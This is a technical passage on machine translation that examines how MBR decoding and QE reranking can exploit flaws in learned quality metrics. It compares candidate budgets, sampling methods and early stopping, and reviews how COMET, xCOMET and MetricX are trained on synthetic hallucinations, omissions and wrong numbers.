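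Choosing the weight is harder than providing the extra compute. The weakest anchor always gives the highest score on the optimized metric, so that metric can't be used to set the weight. It is also unreliable for deciding when to stop training. Yan and colleagues' best checkpoint by BLEURT was the one that wrote hotel reviews. A related metric may be no better, as COMET's score for the broken Czech–Ukrainian model shows. chrF would have caught both failures, but it also penalizes good rewording, so a weight chosen by chrF alone will probably be too high. A small human comparison of two or three weights would be more reliable.

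## Limiting the number of candidates and choosing the sampler

A decoder can only choose among its samples, so it can seldom choose a rare text. With 128 candidates, a text that the model produces once in a million samples can be chosen for at most one source sentence in about 7,800, however highly the metric scores it. Developers can tighten this limit by drawing fewer candidates or by sampling from a narrower range of tokens. Both are easy to do, and drawing fewer candidates also saves computation, but either can remove the best translations along with the worst.

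### Candidates and pseudo-references

MBR decoding has two sample sizes, the number of candidates $N$ and the number of pseudo-references $M$. The same samples usually serve as both, so the two numbers rise together. Adding candidates increases the chance that the metric overrates one of them, while adding pseudo-references only makes the estimate of each candidate's average utility less noisy.

In the selection model, the error variance then has two parts:

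$$\mathrm{var}(E) = b + \frac{v}{M}.$$

Here $b$ is the variance of the metric's own error, which recurs in every comparison, and $v$ is how much a candidate's utility varies from one pseudo-reference to the next. With invented values of 1 for $\mathrm{var}(Q)$ and $b$, and 8 for $v$, going from 4 to 32 to 256 pseudo-references lowers the error variance from 3 to 1.25 to 1.03. With 256 candidates, the expected quality gain rises from 1.4 to 1.9 to 2.0, so most of the improvement comes from the increase from 4 to 32 pseudo-references.

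QE reranking has no pseudo-references, so $N$ is its only budget.

### When more candidates lower quality

When errors are independent and normal, as in the selection model, the expected quality gain is $m_N$ times a positive constant, so expected quality never falls as $N$ grows. $m_N$ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.59 for 128 and 3.25 for 1,024. If $Q$ and $E$ have equal variances, half of the expected score gain is error at each of these sizes.

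Quality falls only if the errors are different, for example if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than would be likely under a normal distribution. Suppose that one sample in a thousand gets a huge bonus from the metric, regardless of its quality. A set of 128 candidates contains such a sample 12% of the time, and a set of 1,024 contains one 64% of the time. Whenever one is present, it is selected, even though its quality is only average.

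The other possibility is that errors rise as quality drops. If both are normally distributed, a candidate with score $s$ has expected quality

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{var}(Q) + \mathrm{cov}(Q, E)}{\mathrm{var}(S)},$$

which decreases with $s$ only if the error rises by more than one point for every point of quality lost. A metric like that would rank candidates backwards on average, and no metric in use is so bad. A more plausible case is a metric that ranks ordinary candidates fairly well but gives top scores to one rare kind of bad text. These are the expected quality gains over a random sample, with the bad text set 5 points below average:

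| Candidates | Normal errors | One in 1,000 overrated, any quality | One in 1,000 overrated, bad text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 128 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −2.4 |

In the last column, quality peaks at around 45 candidates. The metric's own score keeps rising throughout, so it gives no warning.

Independent errors, however large, can't push expected quality below that of a random sample, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. But random samples are often worse than greedy output, so a decoder that fits the middle column could still do worse than greedy decoding.

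### How far selection moves from the model

The KL divergence gives a common scale for comparing selection with training. Let $u$ be the share of the model's samples that score below a given output. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ samples, it has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence from the model is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

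This comes to 0.64 nats (units of natural logarithm) for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16, 3.86 for 128 and 5.93 for 1,024. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie, and when they can, it gives an upper bound. For example, a model that always produces the same translation has a divergence of zero however many times it is sampled.

The formula describes QE reranking well because a QE score depends only on the source and the candidate, so the ranking of all possible outputs is fixed before sampling starts. In MBR decoding, a candidate's score also depends on which pseudo-references the model produces, so a candidate that wins in one draw may lose in the next. This makes the outputs more varied and the true divergence smaller than the formula gives. The formula is still an upper bound as long as the candidates are independent samples. No selection rule can output a given kind of text more often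 than that kind appears among the candidates, and picking the top of a fixed ranking reaches this limit at every score threshold.

In the WALAR experiments, training on MetricX alone raised wrong-language output from 7.7% to 92.4%, which requires a KL divergence of at least 2.1 nats from the original model. QE reranking with 32 candidates can produce a divergence of 2.5 nats. If its metric always scored wrong-language outputs highest, reranking would return one for 92% of sources, because at the original 7.7% rate that share of 32-candidate sets would contain at least one. A small candidate set therefore protects against rare exploits, but hardly at all against faults that the model already makes in one sample out of thirteen.

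The formula also measures distance from the distribution the candidates were sampled from, which can differ from the model's own. If the sampler discards 10% of the probability at each token, a 25-token output is already 2.6 nats from the model before the metric is used to choose a candidate. That extra distance is probably harmless, because it comes from favoring text to which the model assigns high probability.

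### 256 candidates with 4, 32 or 256 pseudo-references

Soetedjo and colleagues varied the number of pseudo-references in a preliminary study. They drew 256 English–German candidates per sentence from M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, and ran MBR decoding with five utilities in turn. For each run, they standardized the scores on all the off-target metrics and averaged them. The baseline, sampled output without MBR decoding, scored 0.02 on this measure. Standard MBR decoding scored as follows:

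| Utility | 4 pseudo-references | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.71 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| chrF | −0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| BLEURT | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | −0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| COMET | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

With 4 pseudo-references, MBR decoding did worse than no MBR decoding for four of the five utilities, but with 256 it did better for all five. Using 32 gave most of the improvement and needed an eighth as many comparisons as using 256.

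The COMET runs show that the utility itself is a poor guide to how many pseudo-references to use. COMET rose by 7.2 points with 4 pseudo-references and by 8.0 with 256, so a developer who watched only COMET might conclude that 4 were nearly enough. But the larger set also recovered 0.8 points of BLEU and 0.8 of chrF.

The study also tried two variants of MBR decoding. Model-based MBR decoding, which uses probability weights, gave nearly the same results as the standard method at 256 pseudo-references. Probabilistic MBR decoding computes only part of the table of utilities and estimates the rest. With 4 pseudo-references, its off-target averages fell to between −1.4 and −1.8, consistent with the idea that a noisier estimate selects worse translations. With 256, the average recovered to 0.78 when COMET was the utility but was still below the baseline with BLEU and chrF. In all three methods,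 the utility metric generally improved more than the other metrics, so none prevents overfitting.

Soetedjo and colleagues conclude that expanding the search space gives the decoder more opportunities to exploit the metric, and they give this as a reason to filter the utilities with singular value decomposition. The conclusion is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They used 256 candidates throughout, and off-target scores improved when they increased the budget they did vary.

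### Ancestral, nucleus and epsilon sampling

The sampler determines what kind of text the candidates contain. Ancestral sampling uses the model's full distribution, which has a tail of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. If the tail has a total probability of 1% at each step, 22% of 25-token outputs will contain at least one token from it.

Nucleus sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$. Epsilon sampling keeps every token with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

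Nucleus and epsilon sampling behave differently when the model is unsure. Suppose a sentence could begin with any of ten equally good tokens, each with probability 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over thousands of unsuitable tokens. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.7$ keeps nine of the good tokens and drops the tenth, which is just as good. With $p = 0.95$ it keeps all ten, but also unsuitable tokens that hold three quarters of the tail's probability. Epsilon sampling with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ keeps only the ten good tokens. When the model is confident and one token has probability 0.97, $p = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ both normally keep only that token.

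Temperature is a separate setting that can be combined with any of these. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At $T = 1.2$, a token that was 90 times as probable as another becomes only about 43 times as probable.

A narrower sampler should reduce exploitation to the extent that metrics misjudge strange text, because it removes the kind of output that raters never scored. It doesn't prevent errors to which the model assigns high probability, such as translating the German "eventuell" ("possibly") as "eventually", and it may make them more common by removing alternatives.

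*Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) compared sampling methods and found epsilon sampling effective for MBR decoding, and researchers who use the method often cite it. Soetedjo and colleagues also cite it as confirmation that MBR decoding overfits its utility metric under various samplers, and their own 2026 results, obtained using epsilon sampling with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, support that. A good sampler improves the candidates but does not make the metric safe to maximize.

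### Separate budgets and separate samplers

The case for treating the two budgets separately goes back to Eikema and Aziz's *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022). They trained small models to translate English to and from German, Romanian and Nepali, using 235,000 to 5.9 million sentence pairs. Their utility was BEER, a non-neural metric trained on human judgements, and they tracked BLEU to detect overfitting.

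When the same samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references, BEER and BLEU rose at similar rates as the number of samples grew from 30 to 405. A further experiment used up to 1,005 candidates but only 10 to 200 pseudo-references. BEER scores generally rose with either number, though each additional pseudo-reference helped less than the one before. Scoring 1,005 candidates against 100 pseudo-references gave better results than scoring 405 against 405 on every language pair, and it took 100,500 utility calls instead of 164,025.

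Eikema and Aziz saw no sign of overfitting in these results, and argued that MBR decoding has no counterpart to the "beam search curse", in which a more thorough search for probable outputs makes translations worse. This seems true for BEER with up to about a thousand candidates. But BLEU is a weak check on a non-neural utility such as BEER, since the two may well make similar errors.

Their method compares less favorably with ordinary beam search. On English–German, its best version scored 65.6 on BEER, the metric it optimized, compared with 65.2 for beam search, but 40.4 on BLEU, compared with 40.8. With three human references per sentence, a slightly different version led by 0.8 on BEER and trailed by 0.2 on BLEU.

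They also found that the best sampler for candidates differs from the best one for pseudo-references. Ancestral samples gave an unbiased estimate of expected utility under the model, while nucleus samples and beam search outputs distorted it. For candidates, ancestral sampling wasted computation on poor translations, and nucleus sampling with $p = 0.7$ produced the largest share of good ones. Beam search also produced good candidates for most language pairs, but many poor ones for English–Nepali. Pooling the outputs of all three methods gave the best results overall.

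The estimate is unbiased with respect to the model's full distribution, including its tail of strange samples, so it is not necessarily better than a biased one. If human translators would never write those samples, leaving them out of the pseudo-references could bring the average closer to human judgement. Eikema and Aziz measured accuracy against the model's own expected utility, so their result doesn't show whether leaving them out would help.

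To make a large candidate set practical, they first filtered it with a utility that takes little compute, the overlap of single words with 50 pseudo-references. They then scored only the best 50 of the 405 candidates with BEER. This took about as much compute as scoring all 405 against 13 pseudo-references, and gained 0.4 to 1.1 points of BEER and 0.2 to 1.9 of BLEU. The method resembles the later two-step ensembles that filter with QE, except that its filter does not use the source.

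Eikema and Aziz acknowledged that bad outputs might exploit a peculiarity of the utility, but thought this unlikely to matter because a translation model gives such outputs little probability. That argument weakens as $N$ grows, since an output with a probability of 0.1% will be missing from most sets of 128 candidates but present in most sets of 1,024.

### Where the gains run out

Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, measured how much search individual sentences need. They drew 1,024 candidates per sentence by epsilon sampling with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, from three sizes of the general-purpose model Qwen3 and from TowerPlus-2B, a small translation model. The test set had 960 English sentences, with translations into Spanish, German and Russian. By repeatedly picking random subsets from each pool, they estimated the average quality $Q(n)$ of the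 selected translation for every budget $n$. A sentence's saturation point is the smallest budget that achieves 95% of its total gain:

$$\min\left\{n : Q(n) \ge Q(1) + 0.95\,\left[Q(1024) - Q(1)\right]\right\}.$$

For TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences had reached this point with 128 candidates. Under the normal model, none would have, because 128 candidates give only 80% of the gain available at 1,024, and reaching 95% takes about 600. Gains on real sentences probably level off sooner because many sentences have only a few good translations, and once the decoder has found one, more candidates add little.

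The 60% figure is weaker evidence about true quality than it seems. All the main experiments measured quality with COMET, which was also the utility for MBR decoding. The MBR results therefore show how quickly gains on the decoder's own objective run out, including any gains from exploiting the metric. The QE reranking results are a better test because candidates were selected with COMETKiwi and evaluated with COMET, though the two metrics are related. The definition of saturation also treats a sentence that search made worse overall as one that needed no more search, because the formula puts its saturation point at one candidate.

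Going from 8 candidates to 256 raised COMET by only about 0.01 for Qwen3-8B, the strongest model, under both decoding methods, on a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect score. The 1.7-billion-parameter version gained 0.02 to 0.04. A developer with a good translation model would therefore have to generate 32 times as many samples to gain about 0.01 on a metric that may overstate the improvement.

Garcia Gilabert and colleagues also looked for ways to predict which sentences would benefit, and found that the best early signal was the model's uncertainty while producing its greedy translation. For MBR decoding with TowerPlus-2B, this uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the total gain but only 0.13 with the saturation point, so how much a sentence would improve was easier to predict than how many candidates it needed.

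In a smaller test with Qwen3-1.7B and up to 128 candidates, the researchers kept COMET as the utility but changed the judge to a compact version of xCOMET. The correlation between uncertainty and total gain fell from 0.49 to 0.27. A large part of what uncertainty predicted was therefore specific to COMET, although this test doesn't measure exploitation directly.

### Stopping when the best score settles

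QUIT, from Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, chooses the budget separately for every sentence while sampling is under way. The system works in batches:

1. Sample eight new candidates and rescore the whole set. In MBR decoding, the new samples also become pseudo-references.
2. Record the best score so far.
3. After every $w$ batches, compare the highest and lowest of the last $w$ records. If they differ by at most 0.001, stop and output the current winner.
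4. Otherwise start a new window, up to a maximum of 512 candidates.

With $w = 8$, the system checks after every 64 candidates. If the best QE score rises from 0.780 to 0.812 during the first window, the range is 0.032 and sampling continues. If the ninth batch then raises the best score to 0.815 and the next seven batches don't improve it, the second window has a range of zero and the system stops at 128 candidates. The improvement from 0.812 to 0.815 doesn't count because it fell between the two windows.

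Chen and colleagues tested this on 19 language pairs from WMT 2024 and 2025 with three translation systems (Qwen3-8B, TranslateGemma and Hy-MT2). They used ancestral sampling at a temperature of 1.2, with COMET as the MBR utility and COMETKiwi for QE reranking. At $w = 8$, MBR decoding used 252 candidates on average and ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as with all 512. QE reranking used 129 on average and ran 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast. Most automatic scores stayed within the researchers' equivalence margins.

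Almost all of the time saved is generation time. For MBR decoding with the full budget, sampling took 53.5 seconds per source segment and scoring took 1.4. Two earlier methods that speed up only the scoring made the whole process at most 5% faster, so the number of candidates is the most important thing to limit. In the older experiments with small translation models, the utility calls took longer than the sampling.

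For QE reranking, QUIT adapts to the sentence much less than its description suggests. If the scores are independent and never tie, the best of the first 128 candidates is equally likely to be any of them. The second window is flat if that candidate arrived among the first 72, which has a probability of 56% whatever the sentence, the metric or the translation model. Extending the calculation to all the windows predicts how many candidates a system would use if it stopped only when the best score was exactly flat:

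| Window $w$ | Predicted average | Observed, threshold of 0.000001 | Observed, threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 64 | 59 |
| 8 | 154 | 144 | 133 |
| 16 | 322 | 303 | 281 |

The observed averages are close to a prediction that uses no information about translation. They are slightly lower, which may be because duplicate candidates tie. The stopping point in QE reranking therefore depends mainly on chance. The researchers' own test also supports this. It measured how well the stopping signal ranked sentences by how much quality they would lose, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.16 for QE reranking and 0.36 for MBR decoding.

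### Less exploitation, or only less cost?

If early stopping in QE reranking is close to a random cut in budget, its results also serve as an experiment on the number of candidates. The table shows WMT 2024 results for two of the systems. GEMBA uses a language model to mark translation errors in the style of MQM. Its scores are negative, and values nearer zero are better. The candidate counts are averages over all systems and both test sets.

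| System | Candidates | COMETKiwi (optimized) | chrF++ | xCOMET | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2 | 57 | 0.829 | 48.8 | 0.881 | −2.03 |
| Hy-MT2 | 129 | 0.832 | 48.5 | 0.882 | −2.06 |
| Hy-MT2 | 273 | 0.834 | 48.2 | 0.882 | −2.16 |
| Hy-MT2 | 512 | 0.837 | 47.7 | 0.880 | −2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 0.807 | 40.7 | 0.746 | −8.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 129 | 0.813 | 40.5 | 0.752 | −7.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 273 | 0.819 | 40.2 | 0.757 | −7.84 |
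| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 0.822 | 39.6 | 0.759 | −7.91 |

For Hy-MT2, the strongest system, more candidates raised COMETKiwi, lowered both chrF++ and GEMBA, and barely changed xCOMET, as would be expected if the search were exploiting the metric. With even shorter windows of two batches, GEMBA was better still, at −1.98. For Qwen3-8B, a wider search improved xCOMET up to 512 candidates and GEMBA up to 273. A weaker system has more real errors that optimizing the metric can remove, so it makes sense that the harm from a wide search appears later.

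The evidence on WMT 2025 is weaker. Hy-MT2 again had a better GEMBA score with early stopping at $w = 8$ than with 512 candidates (−4.74 against −4.88), but its xCOMET score was worse (0.618 against 0.622) and its chrF++ score hardly changed. The other two systems had slightly worse GEMBA scores with early stopping. No human raters assessed these translations.

MBR decoding shows no similar pattern. For Hy-MT2 on WMT 2024, GEMBA stayed between −1.77 and −1.82 and chrF++ between 49.8 and 49.9 at every window size and at the full budget. The number of pseudo-references grew with the number of candidates, so less noise may have offset the extra opportunities for error. A strange candidate also has to score well against the other samples to be chosen, however many there are.

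QUIT therefore limits exploitation only by making the candidate set smaller. Its stopping signal comes from the same metric that the decoder maximizes, so a best score that has stopped rising may belong to an excellent translation or to an overrated one. In QE reranking, if an overrated candidate arrives early, no later candidate will beat it, and the system soon stops and outputs it.

For QE reranking, a fixed budget of 64 or 128 candidates would probably protect about as well as QUIT, with simpler code. The optimized metric can't be used to choose the budget, just as it can't be used to choose the weight of a likelihood term, so a developer would have to compare a few budgets using human ratings or, if those aren't available, different kinds of off-target metrics.

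## Training metrics on synthetic hallucinations, omissions and other errors

Narrowing the search makes the decoder less likely to find a translation the metric overrates, but it doesn't correct the metric's errors. Developers can try to correct them by adding synthetic negatives (damaged texts with low scores) to the metric's training data. This requires no new ratings, and the finished metric takes no longer to run.

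### Why ordinary ratings leave gaps

Many learned metrics are trained to minimize the average squared difference between their scores and the raters' scores. An error that almost never occurs in the rated translations barely affects that average. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2022 count of only five hallucinations in over 100,000 translations from Microsoft's commercial system.

Suppose a metric on a scale from 0 to 1 is typically off by 0.1, but gives 0.8 to hallucinations that should score 0. Ordinary translations then contribute about 0.01 to the average squared error. Hallucinations at the Microsoft rate contribute 0.64 × 0.00005, or about 0.00003, roughly 300 times less. If synthetic hallucinations make up 1% of the training data, their contribution rises to 0.0064, which makes training much more likely to correct the mistake.

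During optimization, the metric also scores random samples, which contain more errors than the polished outputs that teams submit to WMT. For some language pairs with little parallel data, well over 10% of translations can be hallucinations.

### Damage, label, share and stage

These examples show three common kinds of damage:

| Error | Reference translation | Damaged translation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
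| Hallucination | "In that way, twice as many students can be educated as before." | "She booked a return flight and went home the next day." | 25 |
| Omission | "... and imposed sanctions against Iran, which have had hard impacts on its economy." | "... and imposed sanctions." | 12.75 |
| Changed number | "... for 200 yuan stuff." | "... for the 5 yuan stuff." | none (test only) |

The first two come from the training data described in *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), where 25 is the worst possible score. The third comes from a test of xCOMET.

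The label for a synthetic error can be absolute or relative. MetricX-24 uses an absolute label, giving every unrelated sentence a 25. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the human score of the undamaged translation. With a penalty of 0.8, a translation that raters scored at 0.6 gets −0.2 once it contains a wrong number. A relative label suits small errors because it preserves the raters' judgment of the rest of the sentence.

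The recipes also differ in how much synthetic data they use and when:

| Metric | Damage | Label | Share of training data | Training stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, retrained in 2022 | Wrong digits, letters or numbers | Human score minus 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | About 10% | Single stage |
| xCOMET (2023) | Unrelated sentences, repeated phrases | Not reported | Not reported | Second and third of three |
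| MetricX-24 | Six categories | 0 to 25 | About 6%, then about 0.1% | Both of two |

The MetricX-24 shares are calculated from its mixing ratios, 1:100 for each category in the first stage and 1:5,000 in the second. Even the small second-stage share may be useful. Juraska and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MQM ratings alone made the model partly forget language pairs from the first stage, and it could presumably forget rare errors in the same way.

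### What MBR decoding revealed about COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to search for metric errors. They trained two conventional models to translate between German and English, drew 100 ancestral samples per sentence, and used COMET to select among them. The test set had about 1,000 sentences in each direction, with two human translations of each.

Reading the outputs, they noticed wrong numbers and names. For a German sentence about a musician named Green leaving his band in 1970, COMET selected a translation with the year 1980. In another case, it selected a translation that misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". In several such cases, most of the samples had the correct number or name, so the pseudo-references did not cause these errors.

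To check this at scale, a program compared the numbers in each output with those in the source, and personal names with those in the first human translation. The table shows F1 scores in percent. The last row is the version retrained on synthetic errors:

| Output | Numbers, De–En | Numbers, En–De | Names, De–En | Names, En–De |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
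| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 MQM version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The program also flags valid changes, such as "3 pm" becoming "15:00", so even human translations score below 100. The researchers therefore inspected every flagged number in the MBR outputs. With every metric, about 3% of all numbers were false alarms. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. The 2021 version was trained on MQM ratings from professional translators, so more careful ratings did not fix the problem.

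In a second experiment, the researchers measured the cause directly by changing one detail in a human translation, keeping the same 100 pseudo-references, and recording how far its average utility fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.04 on average and changing a name by 0.07, while the same kinds of change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.23. Replacing one human translation with the other moved the score up or down by an average of 0.11. A wrong number therefore affected the COMET score less than a legitimate choice of wording, so the decoder could easily choose a translation with a wrong number if its phrasing scored slightly better.

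The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the samples with two human references and changed details in the beam search output. Changes to numbers lowered the COMET score by 0.07, changes to names by 0.12 and changes to nouns by 0.36. Poor pseudo-references made COMET less sensitive overall, but they did not cause the imbalance.

### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained the 2020 version on its original data, about 640,000 rated translations, plus about 61,000 damaged ones. For each machine translation between German and English that contained a number or a name, a program added, deleted or substituted one character, or replaced a whole number. The program subtracted 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 from the human score, which was measured in standard deviations from the rater's average.

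Here are the resulting falls in average utility. The last two columns show what happens when the "translation" is the untranslated source:

| COMET version | Number changed | Name changed | Noun changed | Source copied, De–En | Source copied, En–De |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.45 |
| Penalty 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.51 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.14 |
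| Penalty 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

With the largest penalty, changing a number lowers the metric's score about ten times as much as before, and slightly more than changing a noun. But substituting a single digit still lowers the score less than substituting a single letter in a noun.

The copied-source columns show a side effect that the researchers do not discuss. With the largest penalty, leaving a German sentence untranslated lowers the score only about half as much as under the original COMET. The drop (0.31) is now smaller than for an English translation in which one whole number is wrong (0.55). This may be because a copy of the source has all its numbers and most of its names right, and the metric was trained to be sensitive to those details. Copying is a known exploit in training, so making the metric more sensitive to numbers and names may have made this other weakness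 worse.

The researchers also tried eight shares of synthetic data, from 0 to 100%, with the penalty of 0.8. Sensitivity to numbers and names, relative to nouns, improved most at 10% and then gradually declined. They explain that when most examples contain an error, the training data has too few correct ones to contrast with them. Agreement with human rankings of translation systems improved slightly at 10% and 25%, then slowly worsened. However, the 40% share that Glushkova and colleagues used in 2023 did not lower agreement with MQM ratings.

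Decoding with the retrained metric is the most important test. Retraining improved all four F1 scores in the table, but it closed only 16% to 41% of the gap between MBR decoding with COMET and beam search. Beam search is a demanding standard, because the ancestral samples used in MBR decoding contain more errors to begin with. But on English–German, MBR decoding with chrF++ or BLEU used the same samples and still did better on numbers and names than with the retrained COMET. The researchers suspect that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, so similarly that fine-tuning can't easily separate them.

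### Fluent damage

A random letter in the middle of a name makes the sentence look odd, so a metric can learn to detect the oddness without checking the meaning. Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, built a tool called SMAUG that produces more natural errors. It has a generation step followed by automatic checks, and it makes five kinds of damage:

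- For a wrong name, the tool hides a name and has the language model mT5 fill the gap. It rejects the result if the new sentence contains a different number of names, if the model has guessed the original, or, optionally, if the edit is smaller than five characters.
- A wrong number works the same way, except that small edits are allowed, since moving a comma can change an amount greatly.
- To reverse the meaning, a second model negates a verb, and a third confirms that the new sentence contradicts the old one.
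- Inserted content comes from mT5 filling up to three gaps between words. The tool keeps the sentence only if it differs by at least eight words.
- For an omission, the tool deletes the text between two punctuation marks, but never the opening phrase.

Alves and colleagues used SMAUG only to test metrics, not to train them. They made 632 test items in three language pairs and checked them by hand. In each item, a metric has to score a sound machine translation above a damaged copy of the human reference. Older metrics mostly failed because the damaged copy still shares nearly all its words with the reference. The neural metrics submitted to WMT in 2022 did much better, but errors in numbers were the hardest category for those that use references.

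QE metrics did better than reference-based ones on all five kinds of error. Because they don't use a reference, they can't give a translation a high score for nearly matching one. MBR decoding has the same problem as reference-based metrics, because a candidate with one wrong number can match its pseudo-references almost word for word.

### xCOMET's three phases

Guerreiro and colleagues made three types of synthetic hallucination. The first replaces the translation with a random sentence. The second replaces it with an unrelated translation that is close in meaning to the source, which is harder to detect. For a German headline about an interstellar visitor crossing our solar system, the substitute was "Comet crossed by other star solar system". The third repeats a phrase of two to four words up to ten times, such as "the island" in a question about the situation on an island.

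xCOMET's training loss mixes its errors on the sentence score with its errors on the word-level severity labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentence}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}}.$$

The first phase uses about a million plain ratings and no word labels, so $\lambda = 0$. The second uses 176,000 examples with MQM annotations, including the synthetic hallucinations, and sets $\lambda$ to 0.983 so that the model mostly learns to locate errors. The third sets $\lambda$ to 0.055 to return the focus to sentence scores, and uses about 25,000 translations, each marked by three annotators, plus more synthetic hallucinations. The word-level loss also weights critical errors more than six times as heavily as correct words, so that rare errors have more influence on training.

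Guerreiro and colleagues tested xCOMET on Chinese–English and Hebrew–English translations damaged with SMAUG. On Chinese–English, the larger model, xCOMET-XXL, found no error in 0.2% of the reversed meanings, 2.9% of the wrong numbers, 6.9% of the wrong names and 10.7% of the insertions. Wrong numbers and names typically lowered the score by about 20 points out of 100. This looks like clear progress on the weakness that Amrhein and Sennrich had found a year earlier, but the cause is uncertain, because xCOMET is also a far larger model and its training data included the deliberate mistakes in DEMETR. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that these additions helped, but they did not train a version without them.

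Real hallucinations gave a more mixed result. On a benchmark of about 3,400 German–English translations, the researchers measured how often a metric ranks a random hallucination below a random other translation:

| Metric | All hallucinations | Unrelated to the source | Repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.865 | 0.907 | 0.922 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.890 | 0.964 | 0.844 |

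xCOMET-XXL did worse than the older COMET on repeated phrases, even though its training data contained synthetic ones. Real repetitions take other forms, such as "sub-sub-sub-scription", where part of a word repeats, so the synthetic examples may not have resembled them closely enough.

### MetricX-24's seven categories

MetricX-24 has the most detailed published results. Juraska and colleagues took 500 rated translations from each of 49 language pairs and damaged them in several ways. (The punctuation examples came from a separate sample.) They then built a test set in the same way from newer data. For each pair of an original text and a damaged one, the metric has to score the original better. The accuracies below are percentages for the version that can work with or without references, tested here with them:

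| Category | Synthetic translation | Label | No synthetic data | With synthetic data | Final metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | 25 | 51.4 | 94.1 | 97.3 |
| Gibberish | Random words in the right language | 25 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Unrelated | A fluent sentence from elsewhere | 25 | 81.0 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Undertranslation | A sentence removed, or 20–80% of the words cut from the end | 5–25 | 68.8 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
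| Duplication | The translation written twice | 25 | 87.6 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| Missing punctuation | The reference without its final mark | 1 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| Reference match | The reference itself | 0 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 75.1 |

(The reference-match examples are positive ones, which teach the metric to give a perfect score to a translation identical to the reference.)

Without synthetic data, the metric failed to score a real translation above an empty string in almost half of the pairs. With it, accuracy was between 94% and 100% in five of the seven categories. The final metric also trained on plain 0–100 ratings in its second stage. Those ratings alone had raised accuracy from 68.8% to 82.3% on undertranslation and to 99.6% on duplication, so more varied human ratings can give some of the same protection. The researchers left the duplication examples out of training because the model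 detected duplicates without them.

The two remaining categories barely improved. For missing punctuation, the label of 1 is correct only if the reference was perfect before its full stop was removed. If it had other errors, the metric is trained on a label that is too generous. Without references, the synthetic data did more harm, and the metric's accuracy on punctuation fell from 77.8% to 69.3%. The source and the reference don't always end with the same punctuation mark, so a rule learned from references can be wrong for the source.

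Agreement with human ratings on ordinary outputs hardly changed. The share of translation pairs ranked correctly went from 61.2% for the version with neither addition to 61.1% for the final metric on English–German, from 54.6% to 55.0% on Chinese–English, and from 57.4% to 57.0% on English–Chinese. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be chance.

Juraska and colleagues kept this approach in MetricX-25, mixing a small proportion of the 2024 synthetic examples into both training stages. They included the language names in the metric's input partly to help it recognize when leaving text untranslated is correct. In contrast, they trained their other 2025 metric, GemSpanEval, only on errors that human annotators had marked. GemSpanEval is a 27-billion-parameter language model that lists the errors in a translation.

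### From a test to an optimizer

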